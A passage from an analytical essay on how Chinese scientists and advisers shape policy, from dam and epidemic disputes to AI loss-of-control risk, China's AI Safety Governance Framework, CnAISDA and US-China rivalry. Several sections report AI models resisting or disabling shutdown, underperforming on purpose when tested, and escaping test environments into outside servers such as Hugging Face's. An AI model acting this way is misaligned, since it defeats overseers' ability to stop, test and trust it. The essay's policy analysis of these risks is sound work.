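Li died of the disease on February 7. Many people expressed grief and anger online, and some demanded freedom of speech in posts that censors soon deleted. In March, central investigators concluded that the reprimand had been improper. The Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family, and in April the government named Li a martyr. The authorities disciplined two local policemen but did not relax the rules on spreading rumours.

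He Zuoxiu had far more protection. He was a physicist who had worked on China's nuclear weapons and belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He was also politically reliable, having attacked the Falun Gong spiritual movement in print before the Party banned it in 1999. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, he argued that China was building nuclear plants too fast and should not build any inland, where an accident could contaminate rivers that supply drinking water to vast numbers of people. In 2015 he told a British newspaper that the country's expansion plans were "insane".

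The government suspended approvals for new plants within a week of Fukushima. In October 2012 it ruled out inland construction until at least 2015, and through 2025 it approved new plants only on the coast. He got much of what he wanted, but he doesn't deserve most of the credit. The suspension came before his main campaign, and officials in Wangjiang, a county in Anhui province, had also petitioned against a planned plant across the Yangtze. The government could also give up inland sites fairly easily, because it still had room to build on the coast.

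### How climate change became a domestic priority

On climate, the decisive expert work came from inside the government. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for years. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) explains that China's leaders were more worried about electricity supply. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to slow China's development.

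In the early 2000s, the Chinese government had twelve agencies study how climate change would affect China. Their report, published in 2006 after four years of work, found that worsening droughts and other effects were already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. Chan thinks this helped the leadership see climate change as a domestic problem rather than a foreign demand. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then president, still insisted that rich countries should cut emissions first, but in 2011 a new five-year plan made clean technology a central goal.

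Public denial of climate change largely stopped at about the same time. Chan leaves open whether censors were responsible. If they were, the state silenced climate deniers in much the same way as it has silenced people who were right about the science.

Chan believes that China's concern is sincere because the country is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since China has continued to build many coal plants. The scientists were also asking for something that turned out to be profitable, as clean technology has given China huge export industries and reduced its dependence on imported oil.

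### What the cases have in common

| Case | Rank | Channel | Timing | Public mobilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Wanli, 1957 | Professor | Official meeting | After approval | None | Overruled; state later rebuilt the dam |
| Three Gorges, 1989 | Journalist, senior experts | Book | Before approval | Considerable | Brief delay; editor jailed |
| Three Gorges, 1992 | Legislators | Vote | After leaders had decided | Little | Dam approved |
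| Li Wenliang, 2020 | Hospital doctor | Private chat | Before lockdown | Huge, after his death | Reprimand, later withdrawn |
| He Zuoxiu, from 2011 | Academy member | Articles, interviews | During a policy review | Some, local | No inland plants through 2025 |
| Climate study, 2006 | Government experts | Official report | Before the main policy shift | None | Climate became a priority |
| Lao, housing compound, 2020 | Professor | Legal opinion | During installation | Hundreds of neighbours | Alternatives to face scans |
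| Lao, cyber ID, 2024 | Professor, 800,000 followers | Weibo | After a year of pilots | Large, online | Post deleted; system launched |
| Zhu Songchun, 2025 | Institute head, government adviser | Conference speech | After AI became a priority | None | "Clarification"; no clear change |

Critics did best when the leadership had not yet committed itself, or when an accident had made it reconsider. Li Rui persuaded Mao before the Three Gorges project had firm approval, while Huang Wanli spoke two years after the legislature had approved Sanmenxia. He Zuoxiu would probably have lost a year earlier, before the Fukushima accident reopened the question. But timing alone is not enough, since the critics of 1989 also spoke before the final decision and won only a delay, which ended when the political climate changed.

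High rank helped critics avoid punishment more than it helped them change policy. Zhu and Lao kept their posts, and He is not known to have been punished for calling national plans insane, whereas the police summoned an ordinary doctor over a private message. But nine dissenting experts and a third of the legislature could not stop the Three Gorges Dam. Rank also gave little protection during the political campaign of 1957.

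The outcome depended more on whether somebody with power had their own reason to agree. Lao's neighbourhood office feared legal trouble, Shaanxi's leaders feared floods, and Wangjiang county did not want a reactor across the river. Concessions also came more easily when they required giving up little. A compound could keep its key cards, and the nuclear industry could keep building on the coast. Nobody in the central government had a comparable reason to give up the cyber ID.

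Public support can help or hurt a critic. Anger over Li's death forced the authorities to clear his name, and the protests of November 2022 probably hastened the end of the pandemic controls. But Lao's large following made her a more important target. A critic who appeals to the public gains influence mainly if the reaction is too large for censors to contain, and nobody can plan a reaction of that size.

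These patterns come from a handful of famous disputes, which are unusual cases. If a scientist privately persuaded a minister to drop a plan, there would be no public critic to study. The sample therefore probably makes Chinese experts look less influential than they are.

### How far AI resembles dams, epidemics and climate

Huang Wanli lost the argument even though he could calculate where the silt would go, and anyone could measure within two years whether he was right. A Chinese scientist who warns that an AI system might escape human control has a weaker technical case, because nobody can calculate in the same way whether or when that will happen.

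The early weeks of the Wuhan outbreak are a closer parallel, because the danger was growing quickly and junior staff saw it first. Engineers at an AI company could be in Li Wenliang's position if they noticed a model deceiving its developers. But an outbreak becomes undeniable once it fills hospitals, and an AI system that was good at deception might give no such sign until it was too late to correct it.

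In most of these cases, the state changed course only after visible damage. It rebuilt Sanmenxia after the silt had built up and cleared Li after he had died. If loss of control over AI were irreversible, officials would have no later chance to admit that the critics had been right.

Smaller failures might still come first and serve as warnings. Chan points to cyberattacks and to a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system got out of control and affected Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models. The Fukushima accident in Japan led China to change its nuclear policy in 2011, so a serious AI accident abroad might have a similar effect. But China had other sources of electricity when it slowed nuclear power development. Pausing frontier AI would mean holding back a technology that the leadership considers central to economic growth and national power, perhaps while the United States continued.

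Climate offers the most hopeful precedent, because Chinese leaders acted on an official study before the worst harm had occurred. Chan argues that they could do the same for AI without believing that superintelligence is near, provided they see the risk as a threat to China rather than a foreign demand. The climate study, however, could cite droughts that were already happening. A similar assessment of AI could document cyberattacks, fraud and misbehaving agents, but its evidence on loss of control would have to come mostly from laboratory tests and forecasts.

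## How experts inside the system influence policy

Government experts wrote the 2006 climate report for government readers, and scientists who worry about losing control of AI have mostly addressed the government too. Their central demand, that AI stay under human control, appeared in a ministry committee's ethics document in 2021. It has since appeared in Xi's speeches and in a national safety framework that officials have revised twice. But none of these texts requires a Chinese company to slow down or stop work on a more capable model.

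### The advisory route

Technology executives dominate much of the American debate on AI policy. Sheehan argues that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, which leaves more room for senior academics. These academics fill government advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops.

Concerns about AI often start in academic papers and at conferences. In June 2023, for example, the Beijing Academy of AI held a full-day forum on frontier safety with prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists. Think tanks then turn these concerns into policy proposals. Many think tanks belong to a ministry or a state university, so advisers and officials sometimes write documents together. According to ChinAI, the four people who wrote one safety report came from the state think tank CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police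 ministry.

Ministries appoint expert committees. Xue Lan chaired the committee that advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance, and Yi Zeng sits on it. Scholars and think tanks can also reach senior leaders through confidential memos known as *neican*, or "internal reference" reports. If a leader writes an instruction on a memo, the ministries concerned have to respond.

Very few experts address the Politburo, whose 24 members hold regular study sessions with an invited lecturer. Wen Gao led its first session on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning briefed the second in April 2025. A concern raised at these sessions may later appear in a speech, a Party decision or a technical document, though not always in that order. Many proposals never get beyond a report.

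Outsiders can see little of the advice experts give officials, because the memos are secret and official summaries of study sessions focus on Xi's remarks and omit most of the lecture. Researchers therefore compare what experts wrote in public with what later appeared in official documents. Similar wording suggests influence but can't prove it, because officials may have found the same idea elsewhere.

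### How "human control" reached Xi's speeches

In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee published six ethical norms for AI, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers this the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered policy. Chinese leaders had long said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, but the context suggested they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. The norms had no legal force and came from a single ministry.

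Two years later, Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles for other countries. In the meantime, ChatGPT had come out, and Andrew Yao and other senior scientists had begun to warn about AI more often and more urgently. They may have persuaded the leadership, or officials may have needed a principle for a technology that had suddenly become important and used the one the committee had already written.

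The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 went further, because it called for a system to oversee AI safety and was binding on the Party. But the main evidence that it covered frontier models was a follow-up article in the *People's Daily*. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote the article. It is therefore weaker evidence than a statement from the central leadership.

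Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two aspects of the term: a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to direct and manage it. A broken industrial robot could meet the first description without threatening humanity, so an official who promises to prevent loss of control might be referring to fairly ordinary malfunctions.

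### Zheng Nanning's briefing

According to the official summary of the April 2025 study session, Xi warned that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of regulation to come.

Zheng's lecture is not public. The best clue to his views is his warning about self-improving AI in a speech at WAIC three months later. Concordia AI reports that only one slide of that speech dealt with safety and governance, while the main subject was how AI systems are learning to understand goals and make plans.

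Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing, which would help explain why Xi talked about emergency response. But the speech was Zheng's first public warning of this kind, so he could also have taken up the subject because Xi had just made it respectable.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official text on these risks. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) states that its purpose is to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and build consensus on AI safety.

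All three versions mention AI escaping human control, but the treatment has changed:

| Version | Scenario | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | None on loss of control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might make a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence and then do these things | A new fifth principle on preventing loss of control |
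| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and some models have resisted shutdown | Same principle, now with AI agents as a leading concern |

In its 2024 version, TC260 treated the danger as remote. It wrote only that such a future could not be ruled out, according to The Straits Times. The last of that version's four governance principles concerned international cooperation.

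The second version added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. In an appendix, the drafters asked developers to build in human control at critical stages so that people make the final decision. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Hong wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations".

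TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a boxed section on unexpected autonomous behaviour. It describes three kinds of incident that had already happened, without naming the models. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script after users told them to stop. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control or interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

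Two passages in version 3.0 closely resemble earlier statements by Xi and Zheng. The principle on loss of control calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three items Xi had listed at the Politburo session. Version 3.0 also warns in its preface that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of its progress may exceed what people can foresee and control. Zheng had said nearly the same in Shanghai 14 months earlier.

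The first match is easy to explain, since Chinese officials routinely repeat Xi's wording. The second is more interesting but does not show that Zheng influenced the text, because Gao had written about self-improving AI in 2021 and the idea was common in both countries by 2026. The incidents in the box probably mattered more than any single adviser.

The framework is also a plan for developing AI. Version 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision with some allowance for mistakes. On catastrophic risk, it proposes research into shared rules rather than binding requirements for companies.

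The framework still has some practical force. In a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that it was not compulsory but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies. A company that ignores it therefore takes a risk. But regulators cannot yet measure companies fully against it. Three days after version 3.0 came out, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported remarks by Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre that helped draft it. He said that China lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

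### How a few scholars built CnAISDA

The experts' most visible success is a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes that test advanced AI models. The two governments announced their institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe how a small group of Chinese scholars then set out to create one for China.

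The idea came up at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by the US-based scientist Max Tegmark. Over the following months, rival groups set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later adopted.

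CnAISDA's founders launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, at an event hosted by research institutes linked to Xue and Yao. Fu Ying became its public champion and called it China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, although its website did not list her. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

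CnAISDA's founders set it up as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, rather than as a new agency. This spared the government from choosing among rival groups, but it also left CnAISDA with few resources of its own. In June 2025 it had no visible budget, dedicated staff or research teams, and it used a phone number and address at Tsinghua. Britain's AI safety institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

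CnAISDA has no known power to inspect a company or delay a model. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. It mainly represents China in talks with other countries' institutes, and also advises the government. Fu said it had government support, and in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's main planning agency, publicly confirmed this. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the planning agency might be its sponsor.

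At the launch, CnAISDA proposed international cooperation in which scientists and governments would agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". CnAISDA also wanted countries to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. These ideas were far more specific than anything in Xi's 2023 initiative.

Its first major event after Paris was a three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025, the first time the conference had devoted one of its main forums to safety. CAICT released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments there, which ask companies to test their models, protect data and set up safety teams. Five more companies had signed, bringing the total to 22. The total was still 22 in January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

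CnAISDA deserves only part of the credit for the commitments, because CAICT and an industry alliance had published the first version two months before the network's launch. The new version told companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but dropped the original references to AI agents and robots, making that commitment vaguer. Concordia AI found that companies gave fairly generic accounts of how they were keeping their commitments.

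The network may already be losing its role. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main institution for AI safety governance. A year later, Framework 3.0 named it as an authoritative platform for international cooperation.

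### What the advice has not achieved

China has no binding rule that limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, in which they told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These precautions are useful, but they concern how a product behaves and do not limit the development of stronger models.

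A general AI law could fill the gap, but it keeps being delayed. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and two groups of legal scholars wrote model drafts. By late 2025, the legislature's plans had become vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded that the law was still under consideration but not urgent. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

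Regulators write rules for one technology or use at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach and lists recent rules on agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. The approach lets regulators respond quickly to a new product, but it is less well suited to loss of control over AI, because the danger may arise before there is a product to regulate.

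Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of the model drafts and wants a broader law. He argues that the existing rules are fragmented and that China must not develop AI first and regulate it later. Once a general law is in place, he would add a "safety valve" that lets the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a general law now.

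Not all of the government's advisers treat loss of control as pressing. In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence scored very high for harm but low for likelihood and technological maturity, which made it a "medium-low" priority. Leaks of personal data from chatbots ranked higher, because they are already common. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

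This is a defensible way to divide a limited budget, but if a risk is treated as urgent only once it is likely in the near term, work on it may start too late, especially if countermeasures take years to develop. The ranking predates most of 2026's incidents, so CAICT might score the risk differently now.

CAICT's testing had moved in the same direction. The safety benchmark it launched in April 2024 tested whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. ChinAI found that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. CAICT's researchers know about the more alarming evidence, and in their January 2026 report they describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven out of 100 trials. But they also write that governments and companies are turning from broad risks to the safety problems that hold back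 industry, and most of their recommendations concern those problems.

Experts can also get an ambitious text published without officials taking it up. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, released a report that Zeng co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report proposed international emergency procedures, including the suspension of risky experiments. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

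### How much does discreet advice achieve?

On an optimistic view, these experts have achieved more in private than they could have through protest. Lao Dongyan's public criticism of the cyber ID did not stop the government from launching it. The science ministry's committee had almost no public audience, but Xi was using its language within two years. Private advice lets leaders change course without admitting a mistake, and it keeps the adviser in a position to try again. Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA "a significant victory" for people who had warned about catastrophic risk for years.

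The comparison overstates the advisers' influence, though, because they asked for much less than Lao did. Lao wanted the police ministry to give up a system it had spent years building. Xi gave up nothing by declaring that people should control AI, and the government gave up very little for CnAISDA.

A more sceptical view is that experts have influence only while it suits the leadership. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, it has less reason to listen to the network once another organisation can fill that place. Geopolitechs argues that much of the academic debate on AI governance has had limited effect on policy. The leadership also decides who briefs the Politburo, so it can choose an adviser whose views it already shares.

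Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much influence advisers have. An adviser who changed a leader's mind would usually be unable to say so, and one who had no effect could let others assume that he did. Zheng's briefing, Yao's warnings, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and the incidents at American companies could each explain why the 2026 framework takes loss of control more seriously than the first one did, and several of them probably contributed.

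The record so far supports a modest version of the hopeful view. Experts put the risk on the agenda and supplied much of the language before the leadership needed it, which may save time if an accident forces a quick decision. They have not yet persuaded the government to make a serious sacrifice. Zhou's safety valve would better test their influence, because the State Council could use it against a Chinese developer, but he wants a general law first, and that law does not exist.

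## How rivalry with the United States shapes what can be said

A Chinese expert who wants the government to slow an AI developer has to consider how the request will look to officials who believe the United States is trying to hold China back. If American executives have just asked for the same thing, colleagues may suspect the expert of helping them, however good the technical argument is. Repeating a request that Xi has already made is safe, so the range of acceptable warnings tends to move with the official line.

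No published rule ties what people in China can say about AI risk to rivalry with the United States. The link is inferred from what officials, state media and experts wrote in 2026, when the two countries began to dispute AI risk openly. Official approval mainly makes warnings of existential danger safer for people with less standing. It is not always necessary, since Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao gave such warnings well before a leading Party journal did.

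### Xi's speech and the articles around it

In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscript*, a sister magazine of the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, published three expert essays under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). One contributor, Yang Jianlei, listed panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang described AI as a tool that extends human abilities rather than a separate mind.

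In his speech at WAIC on July 17, Xi called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He did not explicitly mention extinction or loss of control in that passage. In the next sentence of the speech, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials commonly use to criticise American export controls. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", so he was not presenting safety as a reason to slow down.

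The newsletter ChinaTalk judged in *China's Mythos Moment* that Xi had put technical AI safety on "the highest policy agenda". That may overstate the change, because Xi had promoted human control since 2023. But other people could now build on a recent sentence of his.

A week later, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan on who should take the blame if AI escapes control. That month, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find material about the test. Zhong compared them to an exam candidate who breaks out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paper clips. It also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI escaping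 control completely at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated.

Zhong concluded that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, and then blamed the United States. Zhong argued that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, that the Hugging Face break-in proved this, and that the European Union regulates so strictly that it hampers innovation. Zhong said that refusing to develop or use AI was not an option, and recommended the measures Xi had listed. A writer on a Party website could therefore describe the danger vividly, at least when using an American example and recommending Xi's measures.

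Commercial media also covered the subject. On August 9, Sina Finance columnist 余华莘 (2026) published *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, an introduction to Oxford research on existential risk and to the idea that AI might soon automate its own development. 余华莘 wrote that safety protections lagged seriously behind. Xi's speech may not explain such articles, because the July break-in also gave people a reason to write about these risks, and Duff had found Chinese coverage of similar ideas before the speech.

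### One week in September

American warnings became much louder in early September, and Chinese media at first passed them on. Cowhig (2026), in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates the opening of a September 10 *Global Times* report that relayed three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The translated passage contains no criticism of the researchers or their motives.

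The next day the business site Huxiu republished a WeChat essay, *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), about a future where people lose power to machines. Its author noted that Silicon Valley has a motive to cast itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology. But the people raising the alarm this time had built the models, worked on restraining them or just resigned. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed for long.

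In an essay published on September 12, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to America and the world, but also that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

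The *Global Times* attacked the essay in an editorial on Sunday. The paper complained that calls to slow AI were a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. On Monday the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

Three days before its editorial, the *Global Times* had reported a more frightening prediction from employees of the same company. Unlike Amodei's essay, their warning did not include a plan to keep China behind. The comparison is limited because the earlier article was a news report, and the paper's editorials are usually more combative. Still, it is consistent with how Chinese outlets treated Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which they were willing to translate after removing the passage about the Party.

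The ministry's objection is less clear than the headlines suggest. Guo did not mention slowing down in his published remarks, and he called for "open and inclusive" development. As Sheehan and Zhuang observed, the official attacks barely addressed the idea of a slowdown. But Xinhua, the state news agency, said in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) that Guo was responding to calls by laboratory chiefs to slow AI development, and it left out the chip restrictions. Readers of that report could easily conclude that Beijing opposed the slowdown itself.

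That ambiguity matters to a Chinese scientist who favours a slowdown but opposes the chip restrictions. The two views are consistent, and Guo said nothing that rules out holding both. But an editor who had just read Xinhua might think the scientist's position too close to Amodei's, and it would be safer to wait for an official to draw the distinction.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his essay on the same Sunday as the *Global Times* editorial. He took AI risk very seriously but described different dangers from those that worried the American researchers. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the six risks Chen listed include a threat to the security of China's political regime.

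Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen did not mention human extinction. He was most concerned that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. His second concern was cyberthreats, because AI could make it much easier to collect sensitive and personal information.

According to The Straits Times, Chen also warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and others like them might seriously endanger the computer networks China most depends on. The concern is reasonable because these models are good at finding security flaws. But it is a reason to strengthen Chinese defences, and perhaps Chinese models, rather than to slow down AI development. If the main danger is that a rival has powerful AI, a country that slows down alone makes its position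 worse.

Chen's ministry is responsible for catching spies, so experts with foreign contacts have particular reason to read him closely. A professor can repeat his warning about hostile forces without risk, but one who promotes an American safety group's proposal risks having that group counted among those forces. Nothing in the published accounts of the essay suggests that Chen meant to discourage scientific exchanges on safety, but his warning could make people more careful about them even without mentioning them.

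### The Chinese case for suspicion

Beijing has good reason to be suspicious of the American proposals. If two countries slow down equally, the one that is ahead stays ahead, and if the one behind also can't buy the best chips, the gap may grow. Amodei wanted both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions, and he said openly that the restrictions were meant to preserve America's advantage.

The export restrictions also hurt China. In the June essays, Yang wrote that China still depended on others for high-end training chips and counted this among its main technical bottlenecks. President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, announcing that the government would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", according to a commentary from Brookings, a US think tank. Beijing probably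 saw the dispute as one about how best to stay ahead of China.

The American government was not offering to slow down either. Castillo and Chan report that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down calls to intervene and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese scientist who supported Amodei would have been asking China to trust a plan that the American president had just dismissed.

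Commercial interest gives Chinese readers another reason for doubt. Chinese models are often cheaper to use than leading American ones and, by some measures, about as capable. Rules that slowed Chinese competitors would help Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, whose chief executives all supported a slowdown. Restrictions on access can also harm safety. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful for the work.

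These arguments justify demanding better terms, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary. A slowdown would also cost American companies money, and Jacob Coxon gave up valuable shares when he resigned to warn about AI. Beijing does not always follow its own principle of openness. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Zhong's claim that American carelessness explains loss of control also became harder to defend in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment.

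### Agreements with Washington

While officials were attacking Amodei, the two governments were preparing to discuss many of the same risks. They had agreed in May, during Trump's visit to China, to cooperate on AI "guardrails". Yaqiu Wang calls this agreement one of the summit's few concrete results.

After Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced two agreements, described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Trump preferred to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that the talks were only about machines smarter than people. The announcement did not explain which incidents would qualify or what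 each side would have to tell the other.

China confirmed both agreements. Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), describes China's statement as one page long and light on details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more stable. He was speaking about the whole summit, but a Beijing expert could now cite an agreement between the two leaders when recommending cooperation with the United States on AI incidents.

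The summit also made it easier to present caution as a Chinese virtue. An Agence France-Presse report, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said that the technology must develop under human control. A Chinese scientist who repeated Xi's words could sound more responsible than the American president without siding with an American company.

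The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, reports that Trump said the next day they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's account was short and gave little further detail. Neither government is known to have promised to slow the development of stronger models.

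### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The strongest official warning of the year came on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion"), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that major risks to human survival might even arise.

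In English, an intelligence explosion normally means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. The Chinese term 智能爆发 is less definite. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers took it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could mean only that AI is advancing very quickly. The Sina Finance columnist had used 智能爆炸, a more literal translation of the English phrase, for the self-improvement process. But Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents show signs of continually evolving by themselves and that traditional methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities, so the stronger meaning fits the article well, even if the author chose a vaguer word.

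Readers also disagreed about how much authority the warning carries. Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others might see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Both readings are plausible. *Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, and its editors would be very unlikely to print a warning about human survival that they thought the leadership would reject. But an article by Qing Yuan does not bind a ministry the way a Central Committee decision would.

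The warning is one sentence in a long article, at the end of a paragraph that also covers forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to the "individual countries" that repeatedly impose unilateral export controls. Qing Yuan argues that these controls have damaged trust between the major powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

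Qing Yuan's remedies are surprisingly mild for a threat to human survival, and they don't include slowing AI development. The article repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and calls for both red lines that nobody may cross and room for industry to experiment. Since a comprehensive agreement is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation there might build trust, but it would do little directly to stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goals.

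Chinese companies evidently did not take official concern as an order to stop working on self-improving AI. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu (Z.AI) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". No official is known to have rebuked either company.

The journal repeated the warning on November 27, when its website reprinted the passage in a shorter article on the challenges of AI governance. Other writers have been slower to use such strong language. On December 1 the *People's Daily* published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang built the article around Xi's July speech and called for close monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems. The article lists loss of control among several risks but does not mention human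 survival. One article is weak evidence, but it suggests that repeating Xi's formula was still safer for a provincial official.

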